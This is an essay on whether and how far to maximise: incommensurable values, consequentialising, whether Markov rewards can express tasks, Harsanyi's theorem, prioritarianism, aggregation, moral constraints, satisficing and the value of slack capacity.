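Joseph Raz and Elizabeth Anderson give a different reason for thinking that some goods don't belong in a score. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that being someone's friend partly consists in refusing to consider exchanging the friendship for money, so a person who would name a price, however high, doesn't have that kind of friendship. Anderson argued more generally in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that we value things in different ways. We use tools, respect strangers and love our friends, but a single scale treats these as different amounts of the same attitude.

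If they are right, adding friendship to the objective with a large weight wouldn't fix the objective, because friendship depends on people not treating it as something with a weight. But refusing to trade a friend for money doesn't prove that friendship and money are incomparable. Chang replied in 2001 that people may refuse because they think friendship is far more valuable.

The usual reply to Raz and Anderson is that budgets force trade-offs anyway. People work late instead of seeing their friends, and governments decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Refusing to compare values doesn't remove these choices and may make them worse. Suppose a ministry spends £10 million on railways to save two lives, when the same money spent on roads would save ten. If it does this because it refuses to put a figure on a life, eight more people die as a result.

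People dislike weighing a life against money. In a 2000 study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child and saving the hospital $1 million. Participants judged him more harshly if he thought about it for long, even when he chose to save the child. Their reaction shows how strongly people reject the comparison, but not that they are right to reject it, since the hospital could have used the $1 million to treat other children.

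If any mixture of two available results is also available, every choice that wastes nothing maximises some weighted sum of the values at stake. So anyone who avoids waste acts as if she had put weights on those values, but the weights may differ from one choice to the next. Suppose a man turns down £200 of overtime to sit with a friend in hospital, and a week later accepts £80 of overtime instead of meeting the same friend for a drink. An analyst can infer that the visit was worth at least £200 to him and the drink at most £80. These figures don't help much in predicting what he will do when the friend's father dies, because he was responding to what his friend needed.

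He also never sold the friendship. Raz pointed out that a person may take a job that keeps him away from his wife for a month, yet be insulted if someone offers him money just to stay away from her. A budget forces people to choose how to spend their time and money, but not to treat a relationship as something for sale.

So the reply works for only some goods. One way to identify them is to ask whether the good would lose any of its value if everyone involved knew its price. A crash barrier that saves a life does no less good because the ministry has put a figure on that life. But a lonely man would lose something if he learned that his visitor would accept £50 to stop coming. A charity can therefore compare the cost of visitors' bus fares with the cost of tinned food, as long as the visitors themselves don't weigh their visits against money.

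### Rewriting a moral theory as a score

Some philosophers think a ranking of outcomes can represent even a refusal to trade one value for another. Consequentialism is the view that an action is right if and only if it brings about the best available outcome. To "consequentialise" a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism agree with it about which actions are right. James Dreier described the method in 1993. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the ranking counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. If the theory forbids it absolutely, the ranking gives avoiding broken promises strict priority over everything else. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) argued that any plausible theory can be rewritten this way.

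Brown proved that some moral theories can't be restated as maximising the good, if that means a single complete ranking of options must fit all the theory's verdicts. Such a ranking exists only if the theory meets three conditions. First, it must give the same verdicts to everyone who faces the same options. Second, it must always permit at least one option. Third, if it permits one option and forbids another in the same choice, it must also forbid the second in every other choice where both are available.

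A theory that accepts results that are good enough can break the third condition. Brown's example permits any option with at least 80% of the greatest total welfare available:

| Welfare of the options | Minimum permitted | Options permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100 and 80 | 96 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80 and 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

By Brown's definition, a ranking permits all the best options and no others. The second choice therefore requires 100 and 80 to be equally good. If they were, the first choice would permit both or neither, but it permits only 100.

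Brown's result doesn't entirely contradict Portmore's claim. A theory may tell each person to keep her own promises, even if breaking one would get two other people to keep theirs. Supporters of the method can accommodate this by giving each person her own ranking, but Brown objects that there is then no single thing that everyone ought to maximise. His proof also assumes that the same outcome can appear in different sets of options. If "80 when 120 was available" is a different outcome from "80 when 100 was the most available", the conflict in the table disappears, but the theory must then rank every outcome separately for every set of alternatives.

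Even a successful rewriting may explain nothing. A friend who helps you move house may say she came because she promised. On the rewritten theory, she should come because a world in which she breaks her promise is worse. But if the only reason for ranking that world lower is that breaking the promise is wrong, the ranking adds nothing to her answer. Brown himself defines consequentialism as a claim about *which* actions are right, not about why they are. Nor can matching verdicts show which theory is more basic. *Going Algorithmic* describes "deontologizers", who say they can rewrite any consequentialist theory as a non-consequentialist one.

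### Rewards for machines

Computer scientists have studied a similar question about goals for machines. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much "reward" as possible, a number it receives at each step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of such a number.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some combinations of task and environment, no reward function based only on the machine's current situation and action can capture the task. Suppose a robot passes two windows every night and must leave exactly one open. It earns a for opening the first window, b for closing it, c for opening the second and d for closing it. The two correct plans earn a + d and b + c. The two wrong plans, leaving both open or both closed, earn a + c and b +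 d. The rewards for each pair of plans total a + b + c + d, so the correct plans can't both earn more than the wrong ones.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method for checking whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment. They tried it on random tasks in small simulated environments, and in nearly every setting some tasks were impossible to express, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples. They also showed that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer needs to know where the machine will operate.

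The robot's problem is poor memory, not a conflict of values. If it could see at the second window whether it had opened the first, a simple reward would do. Bowling and colleagues show that if the reward can depend on the full history, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms are enough for it to capture the preferences. If the reward can depend only on the latest step, the preferences must also meet a fifth condition. Roughly, adding the same event to the start of two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them, by an amount that depends only on that event, but can't reverse it. The window task breaks this condition because opening the first window makes it better to close the second, and closing the first makes it better to open the second.

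*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) later reported that several rewards together can describe any set of acceptable behaviours, as long as none of them involves chance. Shakerinava and colleagues found that machines with strictly ranked rewards keep many of the convenient mathematical properties of machines with one reward, but machines that maximise one reward within limits on others do not.

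*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up goals that involve incomparable values. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that evolution produces exactly such goals, because there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better. This is a weak argument against completeness, because a particular grasshopper might still be able to rank everything that matters to it even if nobody can rank the two species.

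Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it stands for. A designer whose reward doesn't work should therefore find out whether the fault lies in the reward or in the preferences. If the reward depends on an earlier event that the machine can't remember, she can give it a memory. If the people it serves can't say how much privacy they would give up for a little more safety, memory won't help, and by choosing a weight she would be making that trade-off for them.

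## Deciding whether total welfare should be maximised at all

If an official knew exactly how well each person's life would go under every policy, she would still need a way to choose between the policies. To maximise welfare, she would add up everyone's welfare under each policy and choose the one with the greatest total. Utilitarians think she should do this, and most also hold that the right action is the one that produces the best outcome.

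Take two ways of distributing welfare between two people:

| | A: 10 and 90 | B: 45 and 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 90 |
| Sum of square roots | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| Welfare of the worst-off person | 10 | 45 |

A has the higher total welfare, but B is better under the other two rules. Many people also prefer B, and a utilitarian has to explain why they are mistaken.

### The case for adding up

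The main attraction of maximising total welfare is its impartiality. A headache is as bad for a stranger as for the official's cousin, so she should count both equally. But impartiality doesn't require addition. Judging outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person is impartial too, because it doesn't matter who that person is. As Hilary Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum everyone's good and bad but never argued for summing.

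The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people and has three premises:

- What is better or worse for each person, including gambles, follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- What is better or worse overall follows them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

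It follows that one outcome is better overall than another exactly when it has a higher weighted sum of individual utilities. If the utilities are on a common scale and everyone counts equally, the weights are equal.

To see why, suppose the numbers in the table are utilities and we toss a fair coin between A and its mirror image, in which the two people swap places. Each person then gets 50 on average, which is better for both than the 45 they would get from B. By the third premise, the toss is better overall than B. By the second, the toss is worth the average of its two outcomes. These are equally good if we are impartial, since they differ only in who gets what. The toss is therefore as good as A, so A must be better than B.

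Anyone who prefers B has to reject one of the steps. The economist Peter Diamond rejected the second premise in 1967 because he thought a coin toss can be fairer than giving the prize to one person outright. If so, the toss may be better than either of its outcomes, and it could be better than B even if A is worse than B.

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities only represent how someone ranks gambles. Suppose the figures in the table measure welfare correctly, but how good a gamble is for each person depends on the average *square root* of welfare. The utilities are then about 3.2, 6.7 and 9.5 for welfare of 10, 45 and 90. The coin toss averages 6.3, so both people should prefer B, and so should Harsanyi. His theorem still holds, but B now ranks higher despite having less total welfare. John Weymark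 formalised Sen's criticism, and his later *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) examines attempts to answer it.

Greaves replies that the dispute is a "semantic storm in a teacup". To say that one gain in welfare is twice as large as another, we need a way to compare their sizes. She argues that before decision theory, the meaning of words such as "well-being" didn't settle which way to use. Harsanyi used gambles to make the idea precise, then showed that overall good is the total of welfare measured this way. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) also defend the relevance of Harsanyi's theorem, by asking when someone can extend a ranking of risk-free outcomes to gambles without breaking his conditions.

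Greaves is right that somebody has to choose a scale. But if the official measures welfare in some other way, such as by life satisfaction, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't necessarily justify maximising that total.

### Losses that nobody makes up for

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It is sensible to put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person suffers and benefits. Rawls thought utilitarians wrongly apply this reasoning to a whole society. In a move from B to A, one person loses 35 and the other gains 45. That would be worthwhile within a single life, but here the person who loses gets nothing in return.

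Utilitarians know that people are separate. Peter Railton's *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality* describes a consequentialist form of respect for persons, in which every person's good has an equal claim on us. A ban on uncompensated losses would also rule out the move from A to B, since it costs the better-off person 45. If the move to B is justified and the move to A isn't, it must be because the worse-off person has the stronger claim.

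Derek Parfit developed this idea in his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991). He started from Thomas Nagel's example of a parent choosing between two places to live. One would give a larger benefit to a healthy child, and the other would give a smaller benefit to a child who is worse off. A utilitarian compares only the sizes of the benefits. On what Parfit called the Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

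The square roots in the table are one way to give such priority. An extra unit of welfare raises the square root about three times as much for someone at 10 as for someone at 90. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines the view generally as ranking outcomes by the sum of a function of each person's welfare, where the function always rises with welfare but rises more slowly at higher levels. Unlike the distributional weights in cost–benefit analysis, this extra weight is a moral judgement, because the numbers being weighted already measure welfare.

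The Priority View differs from valuing equality for its own sake. If equality is good in itself, cutting the better-off person's welfare in A from 90 to 10 would improve the outcome in one respect, although it would help nobody. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. The Priority View avoids it because any loss of welfare lowers the score.

How much priority to give worse-off people is a further question. With square roots, an equal split is better than A as long as each person gets more than 40, so the rule justifies losing at most a fifth of A's total. If only the worst-off person's welfare counts, an equal split of 11 each is better than A, even though it raises one person's welfare by a single unit and reduces the total by 78.

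Harsanyi's argument also reveals a drawback of the Priority View. Suppose again that the figures are both welfare and utility. The coin toss between A and its mirror image gives each person better prospects than B, but a supporter of priority must choose B, because it scores 13.4 and both possible results of the toss score 12.6. She can reply that one of the two people is certain to end up at 10, and that his poor life matters more than the good odds he once had.

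This dispute is about what to maximise. The Priority View replaces total welfare with another score, which an official could maximise just as efficiently.

The new score doesn't remove every difficulty. Robert Nozick, who devised the experience machine, also imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more from any resource than people lose by giving it up. Maximising total welfare would mean sacrificing everyone to it. Suppose this would reduce the welfare of 100 people from 45 to 0 and raise the monster's from 0. The sacrifice would increase the total if the monster ended up above 4,500, but it would increase the sum of square roots only if the monster ended up above 450,000. Giving priority to the worse off therefore makes the sacrifice harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

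One reply is that we can't really imagine such a creature. Every person we know gets less from the hundredth meal than from the first, so our intuitions come from a world in which sharing usually increases total welfare. This is a good reason not to rely too much on the example, but it doesn't show that the sacrifice would be right if a monster did exist.

### Adding many small losses

In Thomas Scanlon's best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a technician named Jones. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can't free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. His injury won't get worse if they wait an hour for the match to end, but the shocks will continue.

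If Jones would lose 1,000 units of welfare from the hour and each viewer would lose a thousandth of a unit from the interruption, leaving him there maximises total welfare once more than a million people are watching. Giving extra weight to Jones's welfare would only raise the number of viewers needed. Scanlon thought that Jones's colleagues should free him however many people are watching, because we should compare individual complaints, and no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as Jones's.

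Alastair Norcross defended the opposite view in *Comparing harms* (1997), holding that enough very small harms can outweigh any harm to one person. He discussed whether it could be permissible to kill one innocent person to relieve a vast number of headaches, and pointed out that, for the sake of convenience, we tolerate speed limits that lead to deaths. Erik Carlson objected in *Aggregating harms* (2008) that Norcross's main argument depends on a false assumption and that the analogy with speed limits is dubious.

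Norcross's second argument, in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), is harder to dismiss. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since the risk would kill five of them on average. It also seems better for five million people each to run that risk than for each to have a headache for 24 hours, since people accept the risk of driving to the chemist for painkillers. It follows that it is better for one person to die than for five million people to have the headache.

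The second step is the weak one. A driver takes the risk for her own benefit, and that doesn't entitle her to ask a stranger to die for it. Norcross can answer that he is comparing how bad the outcomes are, not what anyone may demand. It is hard to explain why curing the headaches would be worth five deaths among the drivers but not one death elsewhere. The argument casts doubt on the claim that no number of headaches could be as bad as a death, but it doesn't establish that Jones has to wait.

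A rule against ever adding up different people's welfare is also hard to accept. If a rescuer can save either one person or five others, most people think she should save the five, even though none of the five has a stronger claim than the one. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) defends a middle position, in which numbers matter when choosing between lives but not when choosing between saving a life and preventing headaches.

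Harms of intermediate severity create a difficulty. Suppose a thousand lost legs are worse than one death, and a billion sprained wrists are worse than a thousand lost legs. If one death is still worse than any number of sprained wrists, the ranking is circular, and an official who can prevent only one of the three harms will always leave a worse one unprevented. She could avoid the circularity by letting the importance of a harm depend on what else is at stake, but then adding a third option might reverse her choice between the first two.

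### Killing one to save five

The harms in the next case are equal in size, so counting small losses isn't the problem. A surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants. A healthy man with suitable organs comes in for a check-up. If she secretly kills him, five people will live and one will die. Nearly everyone thinks she must not do it.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot compared carving up a patient for spare parts with sharing out a scarce drug. One patient needs the whole supply, and five others need only a fifth of it each. In the drug case it is right to save the five, although the same numbers live and die as in the spare-parts case.

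Foot explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties, which are duties not to interfere with someone, from positive duties, which are duties to help. It usually takes more to justify interfering than to justify withholding help. In *Killing and Letting Die*, she imagined rescuers in a jeep hurrying to save five people from the tide. They may drive past one person who needs help elsewhere, but they may not run over a man trapped on the road. Running him over would start the sequence of events that kills him, while driving past the other person would only let an existing sequence continue.

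Foot thought that a railwayman may turn a runaway tram from a track with five people on it to a track with one, because he is diverting a threat that already exists. She also thought it would be wrong to let a beggar die in order to use his body for medicine. Letting him die starts no new threat, so this case needs a further explanation, which is that his death is part of the plan.

A moral constraint forbids certain acts even when they would lead to a better total. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Samuel Scheffler (1985) explained why such constraints are puzzling. Suppose a surgeon can stop five other surgeons from each murdering a patient only by murdering one of her own. If murder is so objectionable, how can it be wrong to bring about fewer murders? Scheffler traced the puzzle to the principle, which people use everywhere, that someone who wants a goal achieved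 should choose whatever achieves it better.

A defender could say that morality gives each surgeon the goal of not committing murder herself, but gives nobody the goal of minimising murders. Scheffler thought this was not enough, because ordinary morality objects to murder from a point of view wider than the murderer's own. That is partly why a surgeon may not commit murder even when it would benefit her. If murders are objectionable from that wider point of view, fewer of them should be preferable.

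Frances Kamm offers a different answer, based on what people are entitled to. If a surgeon could permissibly kill one person to prevent five murders, then it would be permissible to kill anyone, including any of the five, to prevent enough other murders. A constraint against such killing gives each person a higher status. This explains why someone might value the constraint, even though the five still die.

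Scheffler left open whether there is more to rationality than maximising. If there is, the surgeon's example is the clearest case so far where maximising itself is the mistake. Giving murder a huge negative score wouldn't solve the problem, because five murders would still score worse than one. Giving each surgeon her own ranking would leave no shared total to maximise.

### George, Jim and integrity

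Bernard Williams thought utilitarianism also misdescribes the person who acts. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, he described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. George opposes chemical and biological weapons, but someone offers him a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and make faster progress.

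In Williams's other example, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Utilitarianism implies that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot, but he didn't think the answer was obvious.

Bernard Williams objected that utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. In his example, a chemist named George opposes weapons, but utilitarianism treats that opposition as one more preference to weigh against others. George must abandon it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would increase total welfare. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant George's ability to act from the convictions central to his life.

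A utilitarian can count George's distress as a harm, but this treats the distress as the basis of his objection, when he is distressed only because he thinks the work is wrong. A better reply is that other people's lives matter too, and the nineteen villagers could reasonably ask why Jim's integrity matters more than they do. People can also sincerely hold terrible convictions, so integrity by itself can't make an action right.

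As a compromise, Scheffler proposed a prerogative that lets people give their own projects more weight than an impartial calculation would. It would let George refuse the job, provided his refusal didn't cause too much harm. But it wouldn't forbid him to take the job, so it doesn't account for the surgeon's case, in which most people think killing is wrong even if the surgeon is willing to do it.

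### A standard that nobody uses to decide

Many utilitarians answer these objections by distinguishing what makes an action right from how people should decide what to do. Smart defended act-utilitarianism, on which an action's rightness depends only on the total goodness of its consequences. This view doesn't imply that people should calculate those consequences before they act. Henry Sidgwick, whom Smart considered the best exponent of act-utilitarianism, wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that if people bring about more happiness by acting from other motives, utilitarians should prefer those motives.

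The surgeon's case, with made-up figures, shows how the standard and the method can differ. Suppose a hundred surgeons are each sure that secretly killing one patient would save five others, and 60 of them are right. Suppose also that the public finds out about five of the killings, and that after each discovery 100 people die because they are too frightened to go to hospital. The killings would save 300 patients but cause 600 deaths, 100 in the operating theatre and 500 outside it. A utilitarian should therefore want surgeons never to consider killing a patient, even though about 57 of the hundred killings would each have saved four lives overall.

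In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare set out a theory with two levels. In daily life people should follow firm principles, such as keeping promises, because they are short of time and tend to favour themselves. When they have time to reflect, or when their principles conflict, they should ask which principles would do the most good. Only an "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no bias could safely calculate the best action every time.

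Railton (1984) applied the idea to love. In his example, a friend praises John for how well he looks after his wife, Anne. John explains that people should help those they are in a good position to help, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else's. Anne might understandably find this chilling. Another husband, Juan, looks after his wife because he loves her. He also thinks that such love makes the world better, and would try to change how he lives if it didn't. Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist, because he wants his life to do good but doesn't make every decision with that aim in mind.

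*The Alienation Objection* describes this strategy and a second one, in which concern for particular people is part of caring about the general good. On that view, Juan doesn't need to appeal to total welfare to further justify wanting his wife to be happy, because her happiness is part of that total.

Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley think Railton's strategy fails. In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* (1995), they argue that whether a relationship is a friendship depends partly on the conditions under which someone would end it. Suppose a colleague enjoys your company and never thinks about his career when he is with you, but would drop you as soon as you stopped being useful to his career. You might not call him a friend. A consequentialist who would leave when maximising total welfare required it seems to place a similar condition on the relationship,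 however warm his motives are.

Railton's partial answer is that the most beneficial disposition may be a loyalty so firm that Juan would stay even on some occasions when leaving would be better. Ordinary friends' loyalty is conditional too, since they might leave someone who turned out to be a murderer. But the firmer Juan's loyalty is, the more often his theory implies that he acts wrongly by being the kind of person it requires him to be.

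The same awkwardness arises with the surgeon. If she knows that her case is one of the 57, the theory implies that killing the patient is right, even if she was right to become someone who would never do it. Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. A critic would say that the patient's claim not to be killed never depended on hospital attendance.

Sidgwick also accepted the uncomfortable consequence that it may be best for some people to break a rule secretly, if they can break it with good results but others would do harm by copying them. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suits an elite that keeps its real reasons from the people it rules. A public body can hardly defend its policies on these terms.

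Indirect utilitarianism is still good advice for anyone who wants to do good, since people who calculate constantly do less good. It works best as a reply to the complaint that utilitarians make cold spouses and dangerous surgeons. It doesn't affect the choice between A and B, or whether a million viewers outweigh Jones, because those disputes are about which outcome is better, and indirect utilitarianism changes only how people decide.

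### Is there a best state of affairs?

All these arguments assume that one outcome can be better than another overall. Harsanyi makes this assumption explicit in his second premise. Peter Geach doubted that the idea makes sense.

In *Good and Evil* (1956), Geach distinguished two kinds of adjective. We can check that a car is red separately from checking that it is a car. But "small" depends on the noun, so a small elephant isn't small in the way a small flea is. Geach argued that "good" is like "small". To know whether a knife or a stomach is good, we need to know what knives and stomachs do.

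The word "event" is too empty to supply a standard of goodness. Julius Caesar's murder was bad for him as a living creature, good for him as a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, and a good or bad act by his killers. Geach thought it made no sense to ask whether it was simply a good event. If he is right, "the best outcome" lacks a standard to judge by, just as "optimal" does without a stated objective.

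Foot accepted more uses of the phrase. A benevolent person wants others to do well, so if she can rescue either a small group or a large one, she can sensibly call the rescue of the larger group the better outcome. But justice is also a virtue, and it forbids some actions. Foot denied that we can then ask whether a forbidden act and its results would together make a better state of affairs. She suggested that there may be "simply a blank" where consequentialists see the best state of affairs. On her view, a surgeon who refuses to kill someone to save others is therefore not choosing a worse outcome.

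Scheffler found this hard to believe. People who have never accepted consequentialism say things like "breaking my word would have turned out better for everyone, but I couldn't do it", and others understand them. He also pointed out that his puzzle about constraints doesn't mention states of affairs. It requires only that fewer murders would happen, and that it is preferable for none to happen.

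Philosophers still disagree about Geach's argument. *Is anything just plain good?* (Almotahari and Hosein, 2014) renews the case against goodness that isn't relative to a kind of thing. *Consequentialism, Goodness, and States of Affairs* (2017) defends the consequentialist formula against two later critics, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Richard Kraut.

A utilitarian can avoid the dispute about language by defining a better outcome as one with more total welfare, but she then needs a reason beyond the definition to maximise total welfare. If her reason is benevolence, Foot can accept that reason and still ask why benevolence should override justice. Someone who proposes to harm one patient for the good of the rest has to answer that question, but a health authority dividing up a supply of vaccine may never need to, because its job is to help as many people as it can.

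## Deciding how far to optimise

An official who has good reason to maximise something still has to decide how hard to try. She can compare five sites for a clinic or five hundred, and plan for its doctors to be busy half the day or all of it. Pushing harder inflates the forecast for the chosen option, because of the optimiser's curse, and can do damage if the objective is incomplete. It also takes time and can use up capacity that people will need when something goes wrong.

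### Stopping at good enough

Economists traditionally assumed that people compare all their options and choose the best. The American social scientist Herbert Simon doubted this in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), because he knew of no evidence that anyone makes the necessary calculations when a choice is at all complicated. He suggested that people set an "aspiration level", the lowest result they would find satisfactory, and stop looking when they find an option that meets it. The following year he called this satisficing.

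A chess player can save a lot of work by looking only for a clearly winning position. In the middle of a game, the next eight moves by each player can go in about 10²⁴ different ways, but a player searching this way can ignore nearly all of them. When Simon tried this on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

Simon's other example was a person who will sell her house for $15,000 or more. He argued that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before she sees the next. So even though she would presumably rather have $25,000 than $16,000, she may not be able to compare the two offers before deciding.

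Suppose a seller gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere from £200,000 to £300,000, and each week of waiting costs her £2,000. Her results depend on the lowest offer she will accept:

| Lowest acceptable offer | Average wait | Average price | Average left after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | 1 week | £250,000 | £248,000 |
| £260,000 | 2.5 weeks | £280,000 | £275,000 |
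| £280,000 | 5 weeks | £290,000 | £280,000 |
| £290,000 | 10 weeks | £295,000 | £275,000 |
| £298,000 | 50 weeks | £299,000 | £199,000 |

She does best by taking the first offer of at least £280,000. If she turned down an offer of exactly £280,000, she would have a 20% chance of a better one the next week, worth £10,000 more on average, so the expected gain would equal the £2,000 cost of waiting.

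This sort of satisficing is a way of maximising that includes the cost of the search. But the seller can calculate the £280,000 only if she knows what offers to expect, and most sellers don't. Simon's method works without knowing this. The seller can start with a guess, lower it if nobody comes close and raise it if acceptable offers come easily.

### Turning down something better

Suppose offers of £280,000 and £290,000 arrive on the same morning, from equally reliable buyers. Search costs no longer give the seller a reason to take the lower one. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote argued that people can be rational when they knowingly choose what is good enough over what is better for them. His best-known example, in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, is an office worker with a fridge full of free snacks beside her desk. She would enjoy one and is neither dieting nor busy, but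 she leaves them alone because she is content as she is.

Few people would call her irrational, but the example may persuade us only because the snack is worth so little to her. The £10,000 is a harder case. If the seller takes the lower offer because she wants a young family to have the house, her choice makes sense, but then price was not her only aim. If she has no such reason, and could use the money or give it away, it is hard to see why her choice would be reasonable.

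Slote applied the same idea to morality. On his view, an action can be right if its outcome is good enough, even when a better one was available. This appeals to people who think utilitarianism asks too much, since utilitarianism seems to require them to keep giving money away until they are nearly as poor as those they help.

In 2006 the philosopher Ben Bradley objected that such a theory permits people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. Suppose that saving ten people counts as good enough, and that a lifeboat on autopilot is about to pick up twelve. If the captain grabs the wheel and steers away from two of them, ten people survive, so the theory permits this.

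Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, avoids this by limiting the effort that morality can demand, instead of the amount of good. People must do as much good as they can within that limit. If they choose to make a greater effort, they must do as much good as that effort allows. Suppose the limit is 5 units of effort, and someone has four options:

| Effort | Lives saved | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
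| 2 | 1 | No, because 5 units would save 3 |
| 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 8 | 6 | No, because the same effort would save 9 |
| 8 | 9 | Yes |

The captain has no excuse under this rule, because leaving the wheel alone takes no effort. Chappell measures effort by the willpower an action takes, not by what the person gives up. He imagines someone who sets up a large payment to charity while sleepwalking. Letting it go through would cost her as much as making the same donation deliberately, but he thinks it would take less effort.

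Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, considers this a great improvement on Slote's theory but repeats two objections by the philosopher Joe Slater. In the first, someone enters a burning building, though morality doesn't require it, and saves two people but leaves a third because she dislikes him. If her dislike makes saving him even slightly harder, Chappell's rule permits her to leave him. The second is that if the rule ignored such small differences, a woman who gives away all her savings would act wrongly if she chose a slightly less effective charity because it researches the disease her mother worked on.

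Slater's other objection concerns actions just above the limit. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone blocks it by pushing either a sandbag or a man off a bridge. If pushing the sandbag takes slightly more willpower than the limit and pushing the man takes slightly less, the rule permits pushing the man. Chappell had suggested varying the limit so that nobody may do a little good when slightly more effort would do a great deal, but Weber doesn't think Chappell dealt with the problem adequately. *When Enough Is Not Enough* proposes dropping the fixed limit and requiring a high enough ratio of good done to burden.

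The debate supports the view that an official can reject the best plan only for a reason such as the exhaustion it would cause nurses. Calling another plan "good enough" doesn't justify refusing a better one that would burden nobody.

### Job seekers who wanted the best

For *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz followed students at 11 American colleges and universities through their final year. In autumn 2001, 548 of them rated how much they agreed with statements about wanting the best, such as one about checking other radio stations while listening to one they liked. The researchers called the higher-scoring half maximisers and the rest satisficers, and surveyed both groups twice more as they looked for jobs.

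The maximisers found jobs paying an average of $44,515, 20% more than the satisficers' $37,085. But they rated their job satisfaction at 7.02 out of 9, about a third of a standard deviation below the satisficers' 7.58. They also reported more stress, worry and other bad feelings throughout the search.

The salary comparison covered only about 125 students. Maximisers were more common at top universities, but the results held after Iyengar and colleagues allowed for university rank, grades and subject. The less satisfied students tended to fantasise about other jobs and wish they had pursued more options. However, nobody assigned students to maximise, so the study can't show that a satisficer would earn more, or feel worse, if she searched harder. It also measured how students felt about their new jobs when they had spent little or no time in them.

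Another possible explanation in *Maximizers versus satisficers* is that people who try to maximise concentrate on salary, because it is easy to compare, and neglect other things that make a job satisfying. If so, a better idea of what they wanted might have made them happier, however long they searched.

Psychologists have also argued about whether the questionnaire measures maximising at all. Its reliability in this study, meaning how well the answers to different items agreed, was only 0.6, where 1 is perfect. One item is about having a hard time finding clothes you really love. Someone could agree with it because she is indecisive, and indecisive people may be unhappy for other reasons. In 2008 Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse designed a different questionnaire focused on the desire for the best, and found no correlation between its scores and life satisfaction. Nathan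 Cheek and Barry Schwartz later proposed separating the goal of getting the best from the strategy of searching through many alternatives.

High standards may be harmless in themselves. A graduate can hold out for a well-paid job and, once she has accepted one, stop reading job advertisements.

### The value of an idle hour

Slack is capacity left unused in normal times so that it can absorb shocks. A simple model of a queue shows why it is useful, even though it looks like waste to anyone who considers only output per pound.

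Suppose a walk-in clinic has one doctor. Patients arrive at random, and consultations last an hour on average but vary a lot. Let ρ be the share of time the doctor is busy, L the average number of patients in the clinic, and W the average number of hours a patient spends there.

A new patient finds L people ahead of her on average. Each needs another hour on average. (This includes the one already with the doctor, because the model assumes an exponential distribution, in which the time left doesn't depend on the time already spent.) She then needs an hour herself, so W = L + 1. The number of people in the clinic is also the number who arrive per hour multiplied by how long each stays. Since each consultation averages an hour, ρ patients arrive per hour, so L = ρW. Putting the two equations together gives:

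W = 1/(1 − ρ)

Suppose the doctor and the room cost £160 an hour, and an hour of a patient's time is worth £10:

| Share of time the doctor is busy | Average time in the clinic | Doctor and room, per patient | Patient's time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | £320 | £20 | £340 |
| 80% | 5 hours | £200 | £50 | £250 |
| 90% | 10 hours | £178 | £100 | £278 |
| 95% | 20 hours | £168 | £200 | £368 |
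| 99% | 100 hours | £162 | £1,000 | £1,162 |

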